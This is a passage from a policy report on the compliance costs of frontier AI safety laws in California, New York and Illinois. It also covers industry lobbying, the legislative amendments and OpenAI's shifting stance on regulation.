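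Both cases concern what a company promises to do about a dangerous model, which SB 53 lets developers decide for themselves. Neither shows that the companies would have stopped publishing safety policies or system cards, and publication seems more likely to last than those promises. Anthropic replaced its old commitments with regular Risk Reports that are longer than anything SB 53 requires. A revision can also make a policy stricter. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework while it strengthened its safeguards.

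The premise therefore probably holds for the documents, but it is much less certain for the promises in them. It has also become harder to test, because the largest developers have had to publish frameworks and reports since January 2026 and nobody can observe what they would have published voluntarily.

#### What it costs to be bound

A company with a voluntary policy can depart from it at any time and face little more than criticism. That freedom is valuable even to a company that never uses it. Anthropic supported disclosure rules but still wanted some of this freedom. In its December 2025 post on SB 53, it proposed that federal standards be "lightweight requirements that can adapt as consensus best practices emerge".

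SB 53 removes only part of a developer's freedom to depart from its safety commitments. The developer can weaken its framework without the state's approval or advance notice, but it has to justify the change. It can't lawfully ignore a promise that is still in the framework.

To illustrate the possible cost with invented numbers, suppose a safety test costs a company $5 million a year, and there is a 20 percent chance that the company will want to drop it next year. Under a voluntary policy it can simply stop, so that freedom is worth an expected $1 million (20 percent of $5 million). Under SB 53 it must also justify the change publicly.

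- If the justification costs $2 million in staff time and bad publicity, the company drops the test anyway. The law's expected cost is 20 percent of $2 million, or $400,000.
- If the justification costs $6 million, the company keeps the test, because dropping it would cost more than it saves. The law's expected cost is then the full $1 million.

The law costs the company at most what it would have saved by dropping the test. With these numbers, a single test could still cost about as much as all the paperwork, or more. A real framework contains dozens of commitments, although a company is unlikely to want to drop most of them.

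Three things reduce this burden. A company that would have explained the change anyway, as Anthropic did in February, loses little by being required to. Companies can also write flexibility into a framework from the start, for example with a clause like OpenAI's on rival developers. And they can keep their more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy, as Anthropic and OpenAI both have. Each of these makes the law easier to follow but also less likely to affect what the company does.

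A company that tightens its framework after an incident also has to justify the change. This is unlikely to take more than a few days of staff time, because companies are usually happy to explain why they have become more careful.

### A law that costs little may also change little

In the example, SB 53 preserved the safety test only in the case where complying cost the company the most. More generally, a duty to keep a practice costs little and changes little if the company would have kept it anyway, and both the cost and the effect are larger if the company would have dropped it.

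Supporters who present the laws as both nearly free and highly protective have to reconcile those claims. Bores came close when he claimed that RAISE would require few changes and would also keep companies from having a financial reason to abandon their safety plans. Both can be true if the cost comes later. Compliance can cost little while every company wants to follow its plan and become expensive when one no longer does, so a cost estimate made in 2025 would miss most of that later expense.

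Critics have a similar difficulty, because it is hard to argue both that a company's safety plan makes the law unnecessary and that following the plan would be a heavy burden. Rinehart mostly avoids this problem because he objects to requirements that he thinks add work without making anyone safer. He asks, for instance, why a developer whose safety protocols are working should have to keep records for five years. Some duties may fit his description, such as New York's rule on disclosing who owns a developer, which takes staff time and is unlikely to prevent a catastrophe.

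A duty can also be useful without changing how a company behaves or costing it much. An internal-use summary costs the developer little and gives California information the state didn't have before, even if the developer would have assessed the same risks and reached the same decision anyway.

The effect on competitors is less certain. A company may be willing to keep an expensive safeguard if it knows its rivals can't drop theirs. OpenAI's clause suggests that rivals' safeguards matter to its decisions, since it applies only when another developer has released a risky system with weaker protection. But SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safeguards, so a rival could comply with the law and still release the kind of system that would lead OpenAI to lower its own requirements.

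### The cost of security work

The largest publicly known safety costs came from security work rather than paperwork. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its training, isolated its test environments more strictly and expanded its monitoring. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI said the new safeguards required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

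Experts estimated that the computing power OpenAI used just to investigate the breach cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That is 7 to 27 times the highest estimate of what a year of RAISE paperwork costs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

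The pause in training may have cost more than either, but OpenAI did not put a price on the delay.

None of this is a cost of SB 53, because the law lets developers choose their own level of security and does not require them to monitor models during training. OpenAI had its own strong reasons to act after a public failure that harmed another company. The prospect of investigations and lawsuits may have added pressure, though most of that legal risk came from older laws.

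If OpenAI writes the new safeguards into its compliance framework, SB 53 will require it to follow them until it changes the document. The state would then be enforcing an expensive practice that the law itself doesn't require. The expense would count as a cost of the law only if OpenAI would otherwise have cut back.

In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI also asks California to make some of this work compulsory by having SB 53 require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These requirements would probably cost OpenAI less than its competitors, since OpenAI has already paid for much of the work. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which specializes in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expense could become a "moat" protecting established companies if the rules eventually covered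 smaller ones. He added that the protections might still be needed.

### Developers that were doing less

The claim "we already do this" never justified expecting low compliance costs for companies with weaker safety practices. A developer that started late, as xAI did, has to do more of the work on Claude's list, including writing a safety plan.

The paperwork would still be cheap. At $200 an hour, the 400 to 600 hours that Claude estimated for writing a plan would cost $80,000 to $120,000. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that counts as a large developer, even the full 2,810 hours would cost about 0.11 percent of that revenue. That share is much larger than in the $17 billion example, but it seems unlikely to determine whether such a company trains a frontier model.

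The cost of safety testing is harder to predict. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that has done little testing can't legally claim impressive results. It can either build a proper testing program, which may be expensive, or publish a thin framework and admit how little it does. The second option may lose it customers or attract criticism, but wouldn't necessarily violate SB 53.

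If such a company chooses to test more, the law is partly responsible for the extra testing and its cost. The law's share is uncertain because large customers, European rules and the example of other developers also encourage more testing.

Smaller developers face much lower compliance costs. Chamber of Progress argued that SB 53's safety protocols would be a heavy administrative burden for startups, but part of its letter criticized a threshold based on $100 million in computing costs, which the final bill did not use. The enacted law exempts frontier developers below the revenue threshold from most of its duties, and their websites probably already include most of the information they need for their basic reports.

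## Who opposed the bills and what was changed

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that registered a position on SB 53, and it supported the bill. Trade groups whose members included Google, Meta and Amazon registered their opposition. In New York, venture capital firms and trade groups led the campaign against the RAISE Act, while Anthropic criticized the bill but took no official position. Lawmakers in both states removed several provisions that went well beyond the leading companies' existing practice.

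### Registered positions on SB 53

The best record of who stood where is the analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a hearing on 11 September 2025. Anthropic is on the list of supporters, along with labor unions, AI safety groups and the University of California. Nine organizations registered against the bill:

- The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Business Software Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation opposed it outright.
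- The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet and the Insights Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI do not appear on the list as supporters or opponents. The list may have been slightly out of date, since the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to reconsider their positions after the amendments of 5 September.

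Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, had met much more resistance. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organizations registered their opposition before Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Some frontier developers were represented indirectly, through trade groups. Gizmodo names Amazon, Google and Meta as members of groups such as Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) lists Google, Amazon, Apple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as members of Chamber of Progress. Membership is weak evidence of what a company wanted, because a trade group can take a position that some members dislike, though it can also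 object on behalf of a member that prefers to stay quiet.

### What OpenAI, Meta and Google did themselves

Press reports often describe these three companies as opponents of SB 53, on weaker evidence than the label suggests. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* called Meta and OpenAI "among the largest and most vocal opponents of the bill". It cited OpenAI's letter to Newsom and the millions of dollars that the tech industry had put into super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* notes that the letter did not mention SB 53 by name. The letter asked for another way to comply with state rules, which falls short of asking legislators to reject a bill.

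The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025) listed Google with Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz among companies that had warned against state AI laws in general. Google took no public position on SB 53 itself, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

In June 2025, Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* cited a Financial Times report that lobbyists for Meta, Google and Microsoft were pushing for the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. A broad moratorium would probably have blocked both SB 53 and RAISE, without the companies having to criticize either bill.

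Industry critics made their complaints about SB 53 mostly in private, in Wiener's office, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. They said the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. The article doesn't identify the critics, so OpenAI, Meta and Google may or may not have been among them.

Andreessen Horowitz objected to SB 53 by name. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, told Reuters that the biggest danger was the precedent of states taking the lead in regulating a national market.

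Anthropic, which supported SB 53, also spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, according to state records cited by San Francisco Public Press (2026). Amodei later said that Anthropic still preferred a federal standard but had backed a "carefully designed" California bill because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

### Clark's objections to the RAISE Act

On 13 June 2025, the day after the New York Senate passed RAISE, Clark criticized it in a series of posts on X. Anthropic had no official stance on the bill, he said, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. The company had given feedback on earlier drafts, but Clark thought that several problems remained:

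- Some key definitions were so broad or unclear that a developer might not know how to comply.
- A developer with a deficient safety plan might not get a chance to correct it before the state took action.
- The definition of a safety incident was too broad and the 72-hour deadline too short, which could lead companies to flood the state with minor reports.
- The state might impose fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies.

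Gounardes told TechCrunch that the criticism "misses the mark" because he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies. The bill's author made the same point in a longer public reply, writing that the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for their models. The author added that courts normally reserve maximum fines for severe violations, that financial companies already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and that the first report could be short. The author rejected a guaranteed chance to correct violations, arguing that it would leave the law effectively toothless.

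The sponsors had the stronger argument about small companies, because a company that can spend $100 million on computing power is not small in the usual sense. The bill could still have covered a developer with no revenue. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a startup thought to be training very large models before selling anything. The two sides agreed on how the bill handled the chance to correct a plan, but not on whether that was wise.

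Clark criticized the bill but did not call for its defeat. He said Anthropic would keep working on state bills if Congress did nothing, and he wanted those bills to focus on transparency. OpenAI, Google and Meta did not respond when TechCrunch asked for comment.

### Other opposition in New York

Two trade groups, Chamber of Progress and CCIA, went further than Clark and asked Hochul to veto the bill. Chamber of Progress said it would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups. NetChoice, another tech trade group, also opposed it. In August, Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds early-stage startups, were backing the lobbying for a veto.

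The AI Alliance (2025), a group that promotes open-source AI, wrote to the Legislature's leaders two days before the Senate vote. It argued that the developer of an open-source model can't foresee or control what other people do with it, and that the bill would effectively ban the release of large open-source models in New York. Its concern therefore differed from those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which mostly sell access to models they run themselves.

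Bores told Transformer that some groups had engaged substantively with his early drafts, but that some of the loudest opponents, "venture capital groups in California", had declined to suggest edits and then spent money to defeat the bill. This is a sponsor's account of his opponents, but it fits the public record, in which investors were much more visible than the developers the bill would have regulated.

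San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators about the bill, 73 of them in favor, and a poll found that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported it.

### Lobbying and campaign money

The clearest spending figures on either bill are for the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups and venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz. Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reported in June that the group was sending legislators a memo against RAISE and other AI bills. Transformer reported that by October the group had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in New York. It had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising. Almost $60,000 of the advertising money went to Google ads against RAISE, and these ads appeared more than 6 million times.

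The developers' own spending is harder to interpret, because a company can lobby on a bill to defeat it, narrow it or support it, as Anthropic's spending on SB 53 shows. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported in December that Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like RAISE. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reported that Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025.

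Much larger sums went into election campaigns. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, had more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Newsio (2025) also lists the AI startup Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, as backers. It lists Brockman as an individual, so his support does not by itself establish OpenAI's position. Meta launched its own super PAC, also in August 2025, and eventually put $65 million into two super PACs, according to Politico.

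These totals cannot count as spending on SB 53 or RAISE, because the groups were trying to influence many elections and AI policy in general. However, some of the money was directly related to RAISE. The American Prospect reported that in December 2025 a group under Leading the Future released an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress, for writing the bill. Hochul was then deciding whether to sign it.

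Hochul was raising money for her reelection at the same time, and both sides contributed. Bores co-hosted an October event that brought in nearly $250,000 for her campaign. Hochul also raised money in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, an investor who backed Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, president of the trade group Tech:NYC. Hochul's office told Transformer that campaign donations had no effect on government decisions.

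The table summarizes the companies' known positions.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Registered in support | No official position; Clark criticized it |
| OpenAI | None registered; letter to Newsom did not name the bill | Reportedly lobbied Hochul to match SB 53 |
| Google | No public position | No comment in June; parent company lobbied |
| Meta | None registered | No comment in June; lobbied |
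| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed publicly | Backed the campaign for a veto |

### What legislators removed from SB 53

SB 53 was at its strictest in July 2025, after the Assembly privacy committee added several requirements. Legislators cut it back in late August and again on 5 September.

| | Before the cuts | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Published on the company's website | Confidential summaries for the state |
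| Models covered | Large developers' smaller models too | Only models above the computing threshold |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and contractors | Employees in certain safety roles |
| Revenue of a large developer | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

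The audit requirement lasted about six weeks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed it in its July analysis, with audits starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. Transformer reported in early September that legislators had dropped it the week before. Audits would not have started for more than four years, so anyone who fought the requirement was mainly objecting to a future cost or to the principle.

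Some of the less noticed cuts removed more immediate work. The July bill required a transparency report for each new foundation model, meaning any broadly trained general-purpose model, regardless of how much computing power the developer had used. A company that released many small models would have had to write many more reports. The bill also required developers to explain why they had released a model that posed a catastrophic risk, and to disclose how much access outside testers had and what restrictions they worked under. The final law only requires developers to summarize the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

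Raising the revenue threshold helped the leading companies much less. San Francisco Public Press named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as the companies that SB 53 would still cover. Developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million benefited because they kept only the basic duties.

At least one amendment made the bill stricter. The July version defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final law lowered the number to 50. Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, had questioned the higher figure at a hearing.

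### How New York's bill came to match California's

New York legislators dropped outside audits and employee protections from the RAISE Act before passing it in June. The bill still went further than SB 53 in several ways, and Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it.

In December Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of the RAISE Act with wording almost identical to SB 53, according to people who had seen her draft and spoke to Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). City & State (2025) reported that legislators accepted California's law as the base and obtained a handful of changes to strengthen it. Hochul signed RAISE on the understanding that legislators would later pass the agreed changes, known in New York as chapter amendments, and the sponsors introduced the new text in January.

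The amendment was 455 lines long, more than twice the length of the law it replaced. It removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. It also replaced the threshold of $100 million in computing costs with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, which excluded companies like Safe Superintelligence.

The sponsors kept their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but it now applied to fewer events. Under the June bill, a developer would have had to report the theft of model weights even if nobody had yet been hurt. Gounardes's office said he had written it that way to close a loophole in California's bill, but the amendment adopted California's wording.

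Early accounts of the deal could be misleading. In December, San Francisco Public Press wrote that the sponsors had resisted pressure to copy California and preserved their bill's stronger provisions. Once the amendment was public, the outlet called it a "wholesale rewrite" and found that the provisions taken from California's law matched it by about 95 percent.

### Who asked for the changes

Nobody has publicly established who requested most of the amendments to SB 53. The committee's September analysis attributes the cuts to a wish "to address opposition concerns". Wiener's communications director said they came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When San Francisco Public Press asked who had requested particular edits, Wiener's office said it could not answer. The Legislature withheld its correspondence under an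 exemption in the state's open records law.

A few changes have a clearer origin. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team on whistleblower protections because they feared for their trade secrets and reputations. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that legislators, partly at the tech industry's request, had reduced what smaller developers must disclose.

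Even then, the industry did not agree on what it wanted. In a joint letter quoted in the September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet objected to the $500 million revenue threshold. They argued that small developers could also build dangerous models, and that the bill should cover models according to their risk. On this point, the final bill moved away from the position of these groups, three of its best-known critics.

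Hochul's office insisted on using California's text in New York, according to Gounardes, who said "we could not get them to see our point of view". Her reasons are disputed. Bores blamed pressure from Big Tech, according to Fox News. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* quoted an anonymous source who had read her draft and guessed that "the super PAC scared her". San Francisco Public Press reported that OpenAI and Leading the Future had lobbied her to align the bill with SB 53. She then proposed what they had asked for, so it is plausible that they influenced her, but she could also have had her own reasons for wanting two large states to have the same rules.

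### What the removed provisions suggest about cost

Legislators kept the requirements to publish a safety framework and a report on each model, which were closest to what companies already did. Most of the provisions they removed would have given outsiders more information about a company or more power over its decisions. If the companies were responsible for those cuts, they were probably more worried about scrutiny, penalties and losing control over when to release a model than about the staff time needed to comply.

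The audits in New York's early bill would have taken little of a leading developer's staff time, by Claude's rough estimate. But an auditor's finding that the company had broken its own safety policy could have been much more expensive.

The release ban could have cost companies more than any of the paperwork, because it would have applied just when a company was ready to start selling a model. It was removed even though it resembled a promise companies had already made in the Seoul commitments, so resembling a voluntary promise did not guarantee that a provision would survive. Nobody has shown that a developer asked for its removal, and it was not among the problems Clark listed in June.

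The provisions that survived complicate this reading, because they include some that the industry had criticized most specifically. In their joint letter, the three trade groups also called quarterly reporting on internal use unnecessary, objected to justifying redactions, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could act. Legislators kept both requirements, although they let developers propose a different reporting schedule. They did not grant the 60 days.

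## Why companies opposed rules close to their own practice

Companies and trade groups gave several reasons for opposing laws that resembled what leading developers already did, but few concerned the cost of writing a safety framework. OpenAI objected mainly to the prospect of different rules in many states, and it became more supportive once the state laws began to match. Companies probably also wanted to keep their safety commitments flexible, though they had little reason to admit it. The warnings about startups and China applied much more to stricter bills than to the version of SB 53 that Newsom signed.

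### Many laws instead of one

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (March 2025) says a developer could face 50 different safety standards, sets of reporting requirements and agencies. McCune of Andreessen Horowitz made the same complaint about SB 53, telling Industry Insider — California that startups could not cope with "50 compliance regimes". OpenAI wrote in its August 2025 post that 1,000 bills were moving through state legislatures that year. That figure includes AI bills of every kind, so it is a poor guide to how many states were likely to regulate catastrophic risk.

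Paperwork alone would not make a patchwork of state laws expensive for the largest companies. If all 50 states passed a law like SB 53 and a developer had to do the new work from scratch each time, the first year would cost about $20 million. That assumes $408,000 per state, the top of the rough range for that work. The total would be 0.03 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $17 billion a quarter. It would be a serious expense for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, at about 4 percent.

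Conflicting rules would be a bigger problem. A developer can't easily sell one version of a model in New York and another in California, so it may have to satisfy the strictest state everywhere. The two bills conflicted in this way in the summer of 2025, when New York's would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk and California's would not have. A company could be comfortable with SB 53 and still worry about what other legislatures might add.

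New York removed most of the conflict between the two laws when it adopted California's text. The change also made New York's law much milder, so it is a poor test of whether companies wanted consistent rules or weaker ones. OpenAI reportedly lobbied Governor Hochul for the change, and either motive would have given it reason to do so.

Illinois is a better test because its law, SB 315, is stricter than California's and New York's. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the law uses the same thresholds and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as the other two. SB 315 also requires yearly outside audits, and developers must renew their ownership disclosures every year, compared with every two years in New York.

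Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws have effectively created a national standard. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an "emerging patchwork". A developer can probably meet most of the duties with one compliance program, but it will still deal with three agencies and several deadlines.

OpenAI supported SB 315 despite these differences, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). It seems to have accepted some inconsistency when the laws had a common core.

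All three states also let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of some state requirements. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Illinois extends it to frameworks and audits, but only if the federal standard requires audits at least as rigorous as Illinois's.

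These clauses would reduce duplication between state and federal rules. They don't address differences between state laws, because a developer can't use compliance with New York's law to satisfy California's. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law when Morrison Foerster wrote in September 2026, so the clauses had probably saved companies little work by then.

### Legal risk and the freedom to change course

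SB 53 limits a company's freedom to drop its safety promises. No developer appears to have given this as its reason for opposing the bills. Doing so would have meant admitting that it might want to abandon a safety commitment, so the evidence for this motive is indirect.

OpenAI's alternative proposals offer some evidence of why it opposed such rules. In a March 2025 submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Lehane (2025) proposed that AI companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Participating companies would receive protection from some liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such rules was SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom had vetoed. Under either this proposal or the one in his August letter to Newsom, California could not have penalized a participating company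 for breaking its own safety plan.

Other requests fit the same explanation. Clark worried about large fines for technical violations, and three trade groups wanted 60 days to correct a violation before California could act. Anthropic and OpenAI later kept their more ambitious promises in separate voluntary policies.

The legal risk under SB 53 is modest because each developer writes its own safety framework and the penalties are small for such large companies. A company's lawyers might worry more about the lawsuits that could follow if it were found to have broken that framework.

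The main problem with this explanation is Anthropic's support. Its framework scored highest in the study by Stelling and colleagues, and detailed commitments give a company more to violate than vague ones do. If legal exposure were the deciding concern, Anthropic should have been among the most reluctant developers. It may have expected to keep its commitments, or thought that binding its rivals was worth the risk.

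### Fear of stricter laws to come

McCune objected to SB 53 mainly because it would set a precedent for states to take the lead. Supporters did little to ease this concern. Brookings said disclosure would provide information that future AI policy would need. Anthropic endorsed the bill but also suggested ways to go further, such as requiring more detail about safety tests and letting regulators update the rules.

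The critics' argument gained some support about nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, when Illinois enacted a law built on the same template that included the yearly audits legislators in California and New York had removed. Large developers must start the audits in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law also sets requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports.

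*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that these audits check whether a developer followed its own framework, not whether its model's safeguards are adequate. A developer that commits to little is therefore unlikely to be troubled by an audit. The paper adds that several labs' commitments are too vague to audit meaningfully.

Some supporters already want further requirements. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped shape the Illinois bill. He told reporters that the next step would be for outsiders to evaluate a model's risks and judge whether it is ready for release.

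Other governments have also moved toward outside checks. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list several examples:

- Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 to start a pilot program in which up to five expert organizations can assess AI systems.
- California created a process in September for such organizations to qualify, under SB 813, but did not require developers to use them.
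- Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in July, which would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months.

It is harder to show that SB 53 caused any of this. Legislators in California and New York had proposed audits before SB 53 passed, so the idea did not depend on it. Lawmakers also had a separate reason to act, because models had become more capable. The Hugging Face breach did not prompt the Illinois law, because the legislature sent the bill to Governor Pritzker on 26 June, before the breach. SB 53's clearest contribution was a tested text that Illinois could copy.

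Fear of stricter laws explains the behavior of trade groups and investors better than that of the leading developers. Chamber of Progress, CCIA and NetChoice opposed SB 315, while OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. If OpenAI resisted state rules in 2025 mainly to prevent audits, it changed its position within a year.

### Harm to smaller developers

When Newsom signed SB 53, McCune acknowledged that it contained thoughtful provisions for startups. But he said that regulating how companies develop AI risked "squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players", Lima-Strong reported. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by his firm, a16z, argues more broadly that startups and open-source developers can't easily keep a product out of one state or pass the cost of compliance on to customers.

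Most of the concern about burdening startups does not apply to SB 53, because the law exempts developers below its revenue threshold from most of its duties and from the civil penalties. Most startups also do not train models large enough for the law to cover.

The argument was stronger against the RAISE bill of June 2025, which could have covered a startup with no revenue. It was also hard to reconcile with three trade groups' complaint that SB 53 left out small developers.

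Growing companies have a better case. A startup that passes $500 million in revenue takes on the full set of duties the following year. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's plan for federal rules, Khan (2026) compares audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches as it enters the frontier tier. SB 53 places a small burden on a company with that much revenue, but Illinois's audits will increase it. Venture capital firms have good reason to care, since they make much of their money from the few startups that grow this large.

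### Competition with China

In his August 2025 letter to Newsom, Lehane argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if "inconsistent standards" burdened their US competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if regulations had held back California's aerospace industry.

The argument holds only if Chinese developers can avoid the cost and the cost is large enough to slow American ones. The first condition is plausible. SB 53 does not exempt foreign developers, but California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business in the United States. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, points out, though, that China's laws on data labeling and on identifying AI-generated content are stricter than American ones. Those laws deal with different problems, so they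 don't show that Chinese developers face an equivalent of SB 53.

The second condition is much weaker for SB 53. If the paperwork and fees cost a leading developer less than $1 million a year, they will not noticeably affect its ability to compete. Published safety reports might help Chinese companies learn from American ones, although developers can redact sensitive details.

Lehane was writing about state regulation in general. He had made the same argument in his March submission, before SB 53 contained its main transparency duties. There he listed state laws among China's strategic advantages and pointed to 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. He thought officials could enforce such laws more easily against American companies. He also thought some of the laws might reduce the training data available to American developers, but SB 53 does not regulate training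 data.

In both documents, much of the alleged harm comes from the number of state laws and the differences between them. If the states pass matching laws, most of the China argument no longer applies either.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, warned in August 2026 that a federal agency for AI would leave American models in long queues for approval while China avoided the same constraints. His concern about delay barely applies to SB 53, which doesn't require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

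By September 2026, OpenAI was using the same goal of American leadership to argue for regulation. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) said that strong safeguards "are not a concession against innovation", because people and governments would not adopt technology they did not trust. Lehane was describing strong national rules, so he may still have objected to a patchwork of state rules. But he no longer presented safety requirements mainly as a burden that helps China.

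### Trade groups and their members

A trade group can oppose a bill that some of its members would accept. SB 53 regulates only a handful of companies, while groups like TechNet and Chamber of Progress represent the wider technology industry. A member that doesn't train frontier models gains nothing from making its larger competitors publish safety plans, but it may worry that its own products will be regulated next. The group's position can then reflect a fear of precedent that the regulated companies don't share.

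Reactions to SB 53 fit this pattern. Lima-Strong reported that the trade groups CCIA and Chamber of Progress urged Newsom to veto the bill, although some companies that responded mildly to the law belonged to such groups.

The split was clearer in Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic backed a bill that would require them to pay for audits. TechNet representative Ninia Linero told legislators in May 2026 that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

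Trade groups may also have spoken for companies that preferred to stay quiet, and only the groups' internal discussions would show which members asked for a veto.

### The European code

When Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others agreed to follow the EU Code of Practice, RAISE sponsors Gounardes and Bores (2025) accused their opponents of inconsistency and dishonesty. In *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, they wrote that the claim that such safeguards were impossible or bad for business "was always a lie".

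They had a strong point about feasibility, but they didn't identify who had claimed that compliance was infeasible. The most visible opponents of RAISE were investors and trade groups, which do not develop frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon do not appear to have said they could not comply.

Signing the Code was voluntary, but companies selling these models in Europe had to comply with the EU AI Act whether or not they signed. A company might sign because complying without the Code would be worse, and still oppose similar rules elsewhere.

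OpenAI replied that one international code is different from many state laws. R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* defended the letter to Newsom on these grounds, arguing that companies could follow national and global guidelines while Congress worked on a uniform approach. The EU Code covers a market of 27 countries, so a developer doesn't need to prepare separately for France and Germany.

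This distinction is reasonable, but OpenAI weakened it by stressing how similar the Code was to California's plans, because greater similarity would have meant less extra work. OpenAI would still have faced another regulator and another possible source of penalties, which may have been what it most wanted to avoid.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI became much more supportive of regulation during 2026, though it had wanted a single national approach all along.

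| Date | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Voluntary federal partnership, with protection from state rules on frontier models |
| August 2025 | California should accept the EU Code or a federal agreement as compliance |
| April 2026 | Open to a coordinated approach led by Illinois, California and New York |
| June 2026 | Mandatory federal rules, including yearly audits, followed by preemption |
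| July 2026 | Praise for the three matching state laws |
| August 2026 | SB 53 should require more monitoring and security |
| September 2026 | Congress should act before it adjourns; support for four more California bills |

The July statement, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), introduced many readers to the phrase "reverse federalism". Lehane used it to describe states passing similar laws that together amount to a national standard, which Congress can then adopt. He praised Illinois for adding independent audits but warned other states against "policy creep", meaning extra provisions that would make state laws a patchwork again.

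In September he wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. OpenAI did support it by 2026, but the company did not register support while the bill was before the Legislature, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it lobbied against the bill.

#### Changed circumstances

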